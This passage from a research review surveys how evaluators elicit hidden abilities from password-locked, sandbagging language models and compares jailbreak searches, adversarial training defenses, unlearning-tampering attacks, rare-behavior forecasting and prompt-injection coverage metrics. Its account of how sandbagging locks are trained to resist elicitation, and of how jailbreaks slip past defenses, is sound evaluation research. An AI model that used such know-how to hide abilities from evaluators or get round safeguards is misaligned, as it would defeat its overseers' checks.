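|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the reply | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |

On the two models with only a password lock, both input methods clearly beat fine-tuning, and neither required an optimizer. So ordinary text can unlock a hidden ability without containing the password. This doesn't show that fine-tuning is weak in general, because its results on the locked base model varied a lot between runs (standard deviations of 12 and 17 points), and better training might have improved them substantially.

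Whether a prompt can elicit hidden behavior also depends on how the model was trained to hide it. Greenblatt and colleagues included a solved example in every training prompt for their multiple-choice model, and it still learned to answer badly without the password. Someone who expects evaluators to use solved examples can therefore train the model to ignore them.

Le and colleagues revised the verdict on steering in August 2026. Instead of adding a fixed amount of a direction to the activations, their method sets the activation's coordinate along that direction to a chosen value:

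h ↦ h − (h · v)v + t*v.

Here h is the activation, v is a direction of length 1 that separates honest answers from sandbagged ones, and t* is the average coordinate along v when the model answers honestly. In one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the coordinate was about −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. The model stayed locked until the coordinate reached about 31, roughly 60% of the way. Setting it to zero was therefore usually not enough, but setting it to 68 unlocked the model. This threshold helps explain why earlier steering failed.

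Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the accuracy lost to the lock, about as much as fine-tuning. It recovered 94% and 99% on two of the original models from *The Elicitation Game*, but only 44% on a third. On coding tasks, it did well with three models specialized for programming and poorly with a general one.

The method needs examples of the model answering honestly, and for the password-locked models these came from using the password. Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagged answers were enough, and they could come from a harmless science test even when the hidden ability was knowledge of dangerous biology. Without the password, however, the method recovered only about 28%. Directions learned from one way of inducing sandbagging also didn't reliably work on another, so an evaluator can't count on reusing them for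 a different kind of lock.

*Activation Flow* (2026) replaces the honest examples with 40 questions whose correct answers the evaluator knows. On six locked models, average accuracy on four-choice science questions rose from 5% to 85%, compared with 88% for fine-tuning. Forty such answers contain only 80 bits of information, so they can't have supplied the answers to a large set of new questions. Random guessing would give 25%, so a model that scores 5% must know many of the right answers to avoid them. This evidence is missing when the lock makes a model imitate a weaker one.

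Circuit breaking was harder to undo. When Le and colleagues added it to a locked model, their method recovered nothing, and a soft prompt trained to work on all questions recovered at most 2% of the lost accuracy. The model still answered almost as well as before when given the password, so the ability remained and a text input could succeed where the trained soft prompt had failed. In Niyigaba and colleagues' tests, just writing the start of the reply got 60.8% accuracy from a different circuit-broken model, though the two models and tests aren't directly comparable.

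## Do different search spaces expose the same weaknesses?

A soft prompt elicited almost nothing from one circuit-broken model, although a password typed as ordinary text still unlocked it. An evaluator who had tried only soft prompts would have called that model secure. How often this mistake happens depends on whether different searches tend to find the same weaknesses. Adversarial training can test this. Researchers train a model to resist the inputs that one search finds, then attack it with another search. If both searches exploit the same weakness, the training should protect against both.

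### Training against one search and testing with another

Adversarial training repeats three steps.

1. Take a harmful request and search for a version of it, x̂, that makes the current model more likely to give a harmful answer y.
2. Update the weights to lower log p(y | x̂) and to raise the log-probability of a refusal.
3. Train on ordinary questions and answers too, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

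The search in the first step can use any search space. R2D2 trains on suffixes found by greedy coordinate gradient, and because token search is slow, training one 7-billion-parameter model costs about $190. Continuous adversarial training perturbs the request's embeddings instead and costs about $20. Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations in the model's hidden layers. Developers can also train on persuasive paraphrases, such as ones that appeal to authority.

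*MIXAT* (2025) compares these approaches on Zephyr-7B, a chat model from 2023, and adds a mixed method, MixAT. The table gives attack success rates in percent on 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The last column gives the union success rate, which is the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeds. This rate also counts the unaltered request and two further attacks, TAP and AutoDAN.

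| Trained against | Paraphrases | PAIR | Token search | Human-written jailbreaks | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Token search | 65 | 7.5 | 0 | 45 | 77.5 |
| Paraphrases | 2.5 | 15 | 55 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| Embedding perturbations (released model) | 40 | 42.5 | 5 | 5 | 70 |
| Embedding perturbations (retrained) | 25 | 55 | 12.5 | 0 | 67.5 |
| Latent perturbations (version 1) | 62.5 | 85 | 45 | 80 | 97.5 |
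| Latent perturbations (version 2) | 30 | 27.5 | 20 | 15 | 52.5 |
| Paraphrases with perturbed embeddings (MixAT) | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 5 | 15 |
| MixAT plus some token search | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Training on token-search suffixes stopped token search completely, but paraphrases still worked on 65% of requests. After training on paraphrases, the success rate was 2.5% for paraphrases and 55% for token search.

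The gaps don't follow the search spaces exactly. PAIR and the paraphrase attack both write readable prompts, yet the model trained on token search resisted PAIR far better than it resisted the paraphrase attack. General caution may explain part of this, since that model answered only 12 of 40 simple, harmless questions, and a model that refuses nearly everything will look robust in every search space. The paraphrase attack's 65% success rate is more striking given that caution, because the model still hadn't learned to recognize the paraphrases. The paraphrase-trained model answered 94% of a set of harmless requests written to provoke needless refusals, compared with 34% for the model trained on token search.

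The latent rows are hard to interpret. Version 1 barely became more robust. Version 2 scored 22.9% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, so it may have resisted some attacks because it could no longer write useful answers. Both versions came from retraining with public code, because no latent-trained Zephyr model had been released. On Llama-3-8B, the same code produced a model with a union rate of 67.5%, compared with 40% for the version released by the code's developers.

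Two larger comparisons from *MIXAT* show more clearly which kinds of robustness carry over. Again, the figures are success rates in percent.

| Model | Attack | No training | Paraphrase training | Embedding training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Token search | 47.5 | 52.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | PAIR | 67.5 | 22.5 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Token search | 70 | 67.5 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | PAIR | 82.5 | 50 | 72.5 |

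On these models, paraphrase training helped against PAIR but had no measurable effect against token search, while embedding training did the opposite. So robustness carried over from vectors to token strings, and from one kind of readable prompt to another, but hardly at all between these two groups.

MixAT tries to cover both. It takes a paraphrase x′ of the request and perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings, so that its search space is

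{x′ + δ : x′ is a paraphrase of x, and δ has length at most ε}.

MixAT uses these inputs in about half of its training batches and perturbs the original request in the rest. Alternating between plain paraphrases and perturbed requests left a union rate of 22.5% on Zephyr, compared with 15% for MixAT. The attacks also need to be updated as the model changes during training. Generating them all in advance, against the model as it was before this training, raised the union rate on Llama-3-8B from 25% to 52.5%.

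### Why the union is higher than any single rate

If Sᵢ is the set of requests that attack i breaks, out of N requests, then

union success rate = |S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ S_k| / N.

The share of requests broken by at least one attack can't be lower than the best single attack's rate, and it equals that rate only if the best attack breaks everything the others do. On the model trained against token search, paraphrases broke 26 of the 40 requests and all the attacks together broke 31, so other attacks broke five that the paraphrases didn't. On the MixAT model, token search broke five requests, human-written jailbreaks broke two, and nothing else broke any. Together they broke six, so exactly one request was broken by both.

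The gap between the best single attack and all the attacks combined was widest for the released embedding-trained model, where the best attack broke 17 requests and all of them together broke 28. If the attacks had succeeded independently, they would have broken about 33 together. The actual total suggests that some requests are easier for every attack, but that the attacks still differ a good deal in which requests they break.

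A union rate can hide these differences. The model trained on token search and the model trained on paraphrases both had a union rate of 77.5%, although they need nearly opposite fixes. Adding attacks also adds false positives to the union rate, because the judge may label a harmless reply harmful on any of them.

With only 40 requests, the individual rates are also uncertain. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) tested the same released embedding-trained Zephyr model on 40 HarmBench requests. Token search succeeded on 15% of them rather than 5%, a difference of four requests. *MIXAT* gives MixAT's union rate as 15% in its main table and 12.5% in its text. Differences of this size mean little, but the gap between 0% for token search and 65% for paraphrases is much too large to be noise.

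### Why training on vectors helps against tokens

It isn't obvious that embedding training should help against token search, because almost none of the perturbed embeddings match real tokens. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, prove that it can help in a much simpler system. The prompt contains N examples of a linear function, each an input with its correct output, followed by a new input. A small transformer without softmax must infer the function from the examples and predict the output for the new input.

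During training, an adversary may move each example's embedding by up to ε. Afterwards, a different adversary changes the last M inputs themselves by up to ρ each, much as a suffix attack changes the end of a prompt. Fu and Wang prove that the expected error under this second attack is at most

O((1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)) + O(1).

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. O(·) leaves out constant factors. A larger ε increases the denominator, so training against bigger changes to the embeddings lowers the limit on the damage that changes to the input can do.

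The simplest case shows where the protection comes from. Suppose that the inputs are single numbers with a variance of 1, that there are many examples, and that the embedding leaves each number unchanged. Fu and Wang's solution then multiplies the ordinary prediction by

1 / (1 + ε²).

At ε = 1 the prediction is half its normal size, and at ε = 3 it is a tenth. Any error an attacker introduces shrinks by the same factor, but so does the correct answer. The model is harder to manipulate because it responds less to its input, and the O(1) term allows for the resulting loss of accuracy.

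Adversarial training can similarly reduce the quality of real models' answers. When Fu and Wang applied continuous adversarial training to Mistral-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 74.6% to 7.4%, and PAIR's from 56% to 12.2%. But Mistral's length-adjusted win rate against an older reference model, as scored by a judge, fell from 91% to 16%. Llama-2-7B's win rate fell less, from 87% to 68%, but the model also gained less protection. GCG's success rate against it fell from 41% to 23.6%, and the success rate of BEAST, the search that draws its tokens from the model's own predictions, fell only from 18.2% to 17.2%.

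Embedding training worked better here than in *MIXAT*, where it did nothing against PAIR on Llama-3-8B. Fu and Wang used it to cut PAIR's success rate on a Llama model of the same size from 41.8% to 5%. The setups differ in several ways, including how they count successful attacks. Fu and Wang ran every attack prompt five times and reported the average. A model that has lost much of its general ability may also give fewer answers that a judge would call harmful.

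The theory barely applies to PAIR. The theory assumes an attacker who makes limited changes to a few inputs in a prompt of fixed length, while PAIR replaces the whole request with a different and often longer text. The bound also treats the singular values as fixed, but training determines them and could partly cancel the effect of a larger ε by stretching the embeddings. The formula is unlikely to predict success rates for a real language model, but it does give a plausible reason why protection against small changes to vectors should extend to small changes to text.

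### Prompts that the earlier tests missed

MixAT's low union rate covers only the attacks included in it. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) tests another attack on models hardened in various ways. The attack uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text instead of only continuing it. The attacker fixes the harmful reply and has the diffusion model fill in a prompt that would naturally come before it. The table gives success rates in percent on 100 requests to versions of Llama-3-8B. Best-of-N sends many randomly altered copies of each request.

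| Trained against | Token search | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion-written prompts | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Embedding perturbations | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Latent perturbations | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 |
| MixAT plus some token search | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Diffusion-written prompts | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| Diffusion-written prompts with perturbed embeddings | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

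Testing the embedding-trained model with only the first three attacks would have suggested that it failed on 13% to 17% of requests, when the true figure was at least 88%. Diffusion-written prompts alone reached that 88%, and including the other attacks did not raise it, so every request that succeeded with another attack also succeeded with these prompts. Conversely, the model trained only on diffusion-written prompts resisted them fairly well, but Best-of-N broke it on 88% of requests.

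Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing attacks into two groups. Some exploit the quirks of a single model, as GCG suffixes usually do. Others are prompts that would naturally precede a harmful reply in ordinary text, and these should work on many models because their training data is much the same. The diffusion-written prompts did transfer between models better than those from GCG or Best-of-N. Embedding perturbations mostly belong to the first group, so a model trained on perturbed versions of a few hundred fixed requests can still fail on wording it has never seen.

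Their own method, in the last row, combines the two and has by far the lowest union rate, at 32%. The comparison favors it, though, because it trained on prompts from the same diffusion process that later attacked it, although for different requests. The models hardened by earlier methods had not trained on such prompts. How the new method would do against a search it had not trained on is unknown.

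Training on more prompts helped only if the prompts were effective. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts per request and trained one model on the 16 most effective and another on the 16 least effective. After the models were adjusted to be equally willing to answer harmless requests, diffusion-written prompts failed 78% of the time on the first model and 39% on the second. Training on a single effective prompt per request led to a 46% failure rate, which was still better than training on the 16 least effective.

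Results on other defenses are mixed. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a prompt generator that was shown no known jailbreaks, then trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse the generator's prompts. The average harmfulness score under five unfamiliar attacks fell by 43.2%. A model trained in the same way on one fixed family of attacks did not generalize like this. However, all five test attacks write or translate readable text, so the results don't show whether the protection extends to a new search over tokens. The protection also varied across the five attacks. PAIR's score fell by only 20% to 28%, and translating requests into languages such as Zulu worked slightly better than before on one of the two benchmarks.

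*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports the strongest evidence against the idea that different search spaces expose different weaknesses. Its defense rescales selected attention heads in a model. The choice of training examples made almost no difference to the average share of attacks it rejected: 96.4% after training on plain harmful requests alone, 97.2% on GCG suffixes alone, 98.3% on human-written jailbreaks alone, and 96.6% on all three.

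One possible reason is that rescaling a few heads leaves little room to memorize what a particular kind of attack looks like. If most attacks work by weakening the model's response to the harmful request itself, as Arditi and colleagues found for one suffix, then restoring that response could help against all of them. But these results are averages over attacks. With an average failure rate of 3%, the share of requests that fail under at least one attack can be much higher if different attacks cause failures on different requests.

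### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues looked for overlap differently, using models that nobody had trained against any of the prompt searches in the test. They applied eight techniques for removing hazardous biology knowledge to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight versions of the model during each, and added one published model. They then measured how much 11 attacks raised each model's score on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge.

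Five attacks changed only the text: GCG, AutoPrompt, BEAST, a variant of PAIR and a handwritten prompt. The other six were an embedding perturbation, a perturbation of hidden activations, pruning (deleting the least important weights) and three kinds of fine-tuning, one of which used only unrelated encyclopedia text.

The results form a table with 65 rows, one per model, and 11 columns, one per attack. Principal component analysis summarizes each row with a few scores from which all 11 results can be roughly rebuilt. Three scores per model accounted for 89% of the variation. *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (Casper, 2025) takes this as evidence that the attacks exploit related mechanisms.

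Different search spaces seem likely to expose some of the same weaknesses, but the 89% probably overstates how much the prompt searches share with the other attacks. Che and colleagues describe centering each column and weighting the models by how well the removal had worked, but they don't mention rescaling the columns. Without rescaling, attacks with large, varied effects dominate the analysis, and fine-tuning often raised scores by 0.4 when prompts raised them by less than 0.1. Including versions saved at different points in training also adds some correlation, since a later version should resist most attacks better than an early one.

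The correlations between individual attacks are more informative. Among the five text attacks, they ranged from 0.78 to 0.97. Embedding perturbations, latent perturbations, pruning, and fine-tuning on unrelated text also correlated positively with the text attacks, but correlations involving changes to activations or weights were generally weaker and more varied. Fine-tuning on biology papers correlated least with the other attacks.

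Attacks also clustered largely by type, except that pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text behaved most like the text attacks that use no gradients. Perhaps any crude disturbance is enough to restore a weakly suppressed ability, though the experiment doesn't test this.

### How both findings can be true

Across the models in this study, weakness against one text attack correlated strongly with weakness against the others. Yet adversarial training on Zephyr produced models that were safe from one attack and highly vulnerable to another. Both findings can be true because a correlation across models doesn't show that two attacks break the same requests, or that fixing one weakness fixes the other.

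Suppose that token search succeeds on 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of requests to four models, and paraphrasing succeeds on 15%, 25%, 35% and 45%. The two success rates are perfectly correlated across models, even if the two attacks never break the same request. If we add a fifth model, trained only against token search, with rates of 0% and 65%, the correlation drops to −0.16, even though it is still perfect among the other four.

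Models can differ in overall robustness, which affects every attack, and can also have specific blind spots left by their training. Che and colleagues' models mostly differ in overall robustness. Blind spots matter more when a developer has trained on the same kind of attack the evaluator uses, which an outside evaluator often can't check. For example, if GCG suffixes were in the training data, a low success rate for GCG is weaker evidence that the model resists paraphrased attacks.

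Some of the disagreement could also come from differences in method. Che and colleagues fitted one input to work on all questions and measured recovered knowledge, while the adversarial-training studies attacked each request separately and measured compliance.

### Is a stronger attack a safe upper estimate?

If attacks that change a model's activations or weights almost always beat prompts, an evaluator could use them to estimate the most that any prompt could do. Che and colleagues found some support for this. After circuit breaking, text attacks left accuracy close to guessing, while the best change to activations or weights restored most of the lost accuracy. After another technique, ELM, the best text attack raised accuracy from 0.24 to 0.38, and the best change to activations or weights raised it to 0.71.

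For six of the eight techniques, a single fine-tuning update on 64 excerpts from non-hazardous biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points, so most of the knowledge that had seemed missing must still have been in the weights.

The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a proprietary text attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65, though the researchers who ran the other attacks couldn't see that one. In a smaller test with refusals, fine-tuning did at least as well as the text attacks on eight of nine models. The exception was an uncensored model that hardly refused anything even before it was attacked.

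Prompts also worked better than changes to activations or weights in some other cases. On the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which isn't one of the 65, the best text attack reached 0.75 and the best change to activations or weights reached 0.71. Nobody had suppressed anything in that model, so fine-tuning had little to restore, but a good prompt could still help a bit. Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation, often beat single-turn changes to activations or weights. On Niyigaba and colleagues' password-locked models without circuit breaking, solved examples in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning.

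Embedding attacks are a worse choice for an upper estimate. In principle, vectors can do anything that text of the same length can, but a particular search may find much weaker attacks. Mistral-7B, for example, answered fewer harmful requests with soft prompts than when asked directly. Fine-tuning has even less of a formal guarantee, because it changes the model instead of searching a larger set of inputs. Both estimates depend on the attack's settings, which is one reason Hossain and colleagues tune fine-tuning attacks separately for each model.

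An evaluator can also use attacks that alter the model to predict the success of text attacks rather than bound it. When Che and colleagues predicted the worst result of any text attack from four other attacks, the fit improved from 0.77 to 0.83 if the four included attacks that alter the model. These attacks didn't consistently help to predict the average text attack, which other text attacks already predicted well. They also weren't very informative about scores on a different biology test from the UK AI Security Institute, so the relationship may not carry over to another task.

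A safe estimate can still be too high to be useful. Against seven of the eight techniques, the best attack on activations or weights reached between 0.57 and 0.71, close to the original model's 0.70, so these scores hardly distinguish the techniques. Against the eighth, TAR, the best attack reached only 0.36, but TAR's models struggled to write fluent text. Casper argues that resistance to fine-tuning on a few examples could support a safety case even for a model whose weights stay private. Such resistance would be good evidence, though the exceptions show that it wouldn't be proof, and none of the eight techniques produced a useful model that had it.

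## How can an evaluator measure what a search has missed?

Attacks that alter a model's weights can suggest how bad the worst prompt might be, but they don't show how many distinct failures the model has or how often users will run into them. An attack success rate doesn't show this either, because it conflates three quantities that can differ greatly: whether any input triggers a behavior (reachability), how often the behavior would occur in use (frequency), and what share of the model's distinct failures the search found (coverage).

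### Ten failures and two searches

Suppose a model has ten distinct failures, and an evaluator runs two searches on the same 20 requests. Each search succeeds on 12 requests, a success rate of 60%. The table shows how many successes exposed each failure.

| Search | Failure 1 | Failure 2 | Failures 3 to 8 | Failures 9 and 10 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 10 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 each | 0 | 8 of 10 |

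The developer learns far more from search B. But if failure 9 occurs in one real conversation in a thousand, and the other nine together occur in one in ten million, then search B found 80% of the failures and missed the only one that many users will see.

Real evaluators don't have the list of ten, so they have to estimate frequency and coverage from what they found. Every method of estimating them relies on assumptions.

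### Forecasting rare behavior from a small test

The simplest way to estimate how often a model shows a behavior is to run it on a random sample of realistic inputs. If none of 10,000 replies shows the behavior, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A rate just under that would still produce nearly 300,000 failures over a billion queries. *Low Probability Estimation*, a post on the Alignment Research Center's research agenda, starts from the same problem, with a budget of 10,000 inputs and a catastrophe too rare to appear reliably among them.

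Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the behavior. Two queries that the model refuses in every test may have probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion, and the first is much more worrying.

The highest elicitation probabilities turn out to grow predictably with the number of queries. If Q(n) is the level that only one query in n exceeds, then roughly

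−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−c).

Jones and colleagues estimate C and c from the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extrapolate to a larger n. In an invented example, −ln Q is 10 for the top query in 100 and 7 for the top query in 1,000, or probabilities of 0.005% and 0.09%. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q by 0.7, so the forecast is 4.9 for the top query in 10,000 and 3.43 for the top query in 100,000, or probabilities of 0.7% and 3%.

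They also forecast the chance that at least one of n replies shows the behavior,

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. This can be high even if no single query works well. With 100,000 queries that each succeed once in 100,000 tries, it is 63%.

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances and tested the queries on Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast how effective the best of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both numbers cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts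 were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error in that test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5.

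The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, much less than the gap between a typical test and billions of queries.

The forecast would probably fail completely for a model with a backdoor. If the model shows a behavior only after a password, the ten highest probabilities from queries without the password can't be used to predict how it would behave with the password.

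### Turning a search's finds into a lower bound

A search can find behavior that random queries would almost never produce, but its success rate greatly overstates how often that behavior occurs. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving each successful input less weight the more the search raised its probability.

The nonprofit lab Transluce used this idea in 2025 to create the propensity bound, or PRBO. 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a short profile of the lab, describes the PRBO as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's replies meet criteria written in ordinary language. It relies on a second model, the proposal, which shows the behavior more readily than the target model does. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the evaluator samples replies from the proposal and then adjusts for how likely the target would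 have been to write them.

Take the simplest case, in which a reply either shows the behavior or doesn't and the proposal q writes only replies that do. Let P(x) be the chance that the target model p shows the behavior in response to prompt x. Then

log P(x) ≥ the average of log p(y | x) − log q(y | x) over replies y drawn from q.

Suppose only two replies to a prompt show the behavior, and the target produces them with probabilities 0.0009 and 0.0001. The true rate is 0.001, so an evaluator would need about a thousand samples to see one. If the proposal produces each reply half the time, the ratios p/q are 0.0018 and 0.0002, and their average is the true rate, 0.001. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios and exponentiating the result gives 0.0006. This method gives a lower bound on the true rate, which is exact only when the ratios are equal. That would happen here if the proposal produced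 the replies with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, in the same proportion as the target, because both ratios would then be 0.001.

The logarithm makes the estimate less dependent on a few huge ratios. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann describes the bound as a smoother reward for training prompt generators when successes are rare.

This gives a bound for one prompt. To estimate frequency in use, the evaluator has to weight the prompts too. If u(x) is how often users send prompt x and g(x) is how often the generator writes it, then

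frequency in use ≥ the average of [u(x) / g(x)] · P(x) over prompts x drawn from g.

The inequality holds because any prompts the generator can't write could only add to the total. Suppose a generator asks a certain kind of question half the time, and the model gives a bad answer to 20% of them. These questions then contribute 10 percentage points to the generator's success rate. If users ask such a question once in a million conversations, the frequency of bad answers in use is at least 0.000001 × 0.2, or one in five million conversations.

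The hard part is estimating u(x), because users will almost never send a generator's exact prompt. The evaluator therefore has to count similar prompts together. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories of user queries instead of individual strings, and a developer could measure how much real traffic falls into such a category.

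The bound also needs the target's probabilities, which many closed models don't reveal, and an accurate judge, because a false positive can push the estimate above the true rate. Chance can do the same when the sample is small. If the proposal favors replies that the target would hardly ever write, the bound may be far too low to be useful.

Burzyński and colleagues tested the propensity bound as a training reward, using a different kind of proposal from Transluce's. Generators trained with it on eight harmful behaviors were then used to elicit 39 other behaviors, and succeeded in 60% of attempts on one open model and 63% on another. Generators trained on one behavior at a time almost always failed. These figures measure how useful the bound is for training, not how close it is to the true frequency.

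For behaviors that aren't too rare, an evaluator can avoid the bound by finding prompts first and sampling many replies to each. In Transluce's *WeirdChat* (2026), Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues used this method to collect over 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful behavior in six open-weight models. They grouped similar prompts and estimated how often each group produced the behavior, with rates ranging from 1% of replies to nearly all of them. In one harmless example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked in English about the ethics of an overcrowded lifeboat. The search often exploited gaps in the judge's rules, so people had to review the finds and correct the rules over several rounds. An early judge, for example, counted advice to apply ice to the skin as harmful.

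These rates are conditional on prompts that came from a search. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) similarly measures how often a behavior appears across model-generated scenarios. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) shows how much such numbers depend on the search method. Its stronger search raised the average presence of one harmful behavior in Qwen3.5-4B from 51% to 100% and overturned the earlier safety rankings of the models it tested.

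### Measuring variety

Coverage is harder to estimate than frequency because nobody knows how many failures there are. Many evaluators therefore measure how evenly a search's successes spread over a list of categories. He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, use two such measures for attacks on AI agents. If p_k is the share of finds in category k, and there are K categories, then

normalized entropy = −Σ p_k ln p_k / ln K

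and

Gini-Simpson index = 1 − Σ p_k².

Normalized entropy is 0 when all the finds fall into one category and 1 when they are spread evenly over all categories. The Gini-Simpson index is the chance that two finds drawn at random belong to different categories. Entropy is more sensitive to rare categories than the Gini-Simpson index, which depends mostly on the common ones.

With the ten failures as categories, search A in the invented example above scores 0.30 on entropy and 0.50 on the Gini-Simpson index, and search B scores 0.79 and 0.78. If the evaluator instead sorts the same failures into two broad groups, with failures 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in one group and the rest in the other, search A's successes split six and six, for an entropy of 1, and search B's split nine and three, for an entropy of 0.81. Search A now looks more varied than search B, although the results of both searches are unchanged.

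Coverage scores depend on the categories in the same way. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 47 vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B and full coverage of six threat categories, including reward hacking and sandbagging. One vulnerability was enough to cover a category. A model can sandbag in many ways, so a search with full coverage may have found only one of them.

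He and colleagues also count distinct finds, where a find is a combination of a harmful consequence, a method and the place where the attacker hides the instruction. A version of their system that only refined promising attacks succeeded in 45.5% of tests and made 24 distinct finds, while a version that only explored new attacks succeeded in 40.0% and made 81. An evaluator who compared only success rates would have chosen the first version, which made less than a third as many distinct finds.

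### The case for reporting coverage beside success

Damianakis and Psounis (2026) argue in *AUTOPI* that evaluators should report technique coverage with every success rate. They study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. An agent is only as secure as its weakest point, so a test that leaves out a technique can make the agent look safer than it is. They cite a Google result in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker could use only one type of spoofing. The general attacker could have used that technique, but evidently didn't use it enough.

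The paper's own attacker, AutoPI, works through a published list of 34 techniques, divided into 132 sub-techniques. For each scenario, a language model writes one injection per sub-technique, then rewrites the failures using a judge's feedback. The table compares AutoPI with two attackers that learn before the attack, on 949 scenarios with Qwen3.6-35B as the target.

| Attacker | Success rate | Techniques covered (of 34) | Sub-techniques covered (of 132) |
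|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |
| AutoPI, refining one strong template | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |

Climbing the Hill, which uses reinforcement learning, broke about twice as many scenarios as the full sweep but covered ten fewer techniques. Over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. Prompt generators tend to collapse in this way when they are rewarded only for success.

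The comparison favors AutoPI because it searches the same list that the scoring uses. Damianakis and Psounis tried to correct for this by labeling every attack from its text alone and comparing equal numbers of successes. With 98 successes each, the full sweep covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. On a measure of variety that doesn't use the list, PIMiner matched the full sweep with one text-embedding model and beat it with another. But the full sweep led on the harder scenarios, where the benchmark's standard attack had failed. Its advantage in variety seems real, but smaller than the gap between 31 and 22.

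The coverage figure also reflects only the techniques on the list. AutoPI runs no token-level optimizer, so its 31 techniques leave out the strings that greedy coordinate gradient would find.

### What overlap suggests about the remainder

The union success rate counts what several methods found together, while the overlap between them gives a hint of what is left. Ecologists use the same idea to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later see how many of a second catch have marks. If one search finds n₁ failures, another finds n₂, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

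N = n₁ · n₂ / m.

The formula assumes that the searches are independent. The second search should then find the same share of all failures (n₂/N) as it finds of the first search's failures (m/n₁).

In the AutoPI results, the full sweep covered 31 techniques and the three rival attackers together covered 28. They had 25 in common, which gives an estimated total of 34.7. The list contains 34 techniques, and together they found all of them. The estimate was nearly right, but this was an easy test because hardly anything was left to find. It also can't reveal a technique that isn't on the list.

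The estimate is too optimistic when the same failures are easy for both searches to find. Suppose a model has 100 failures, 50 easy to find and 50 hard, and each of two searches independently finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones.

- Each search finds 40 easy failures and 10 hard ones, for a total of 50.
- They share 32 easy failures and 2 hard ones, for a total of 34.
- Together they find 66, and the formula estimates a total of 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74.

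The evaluator would conclude that about eight failures remain, when 34 do. Failures that neither search can reach make the underestimate worse, because they never affect the overlap. Two prompt generators that avoid gibberish could find almost all the same failures and both miss every failure that needs a strange string.

Small overlaps also make the estimate unstable. On the model hardened with MixAT, token search broke five requests and human-written jailbreaks broke two, including one that token search also broke. The formula gives a total of ten, but it would give five if token search had broken both of the requests that the jailbreaks broke.

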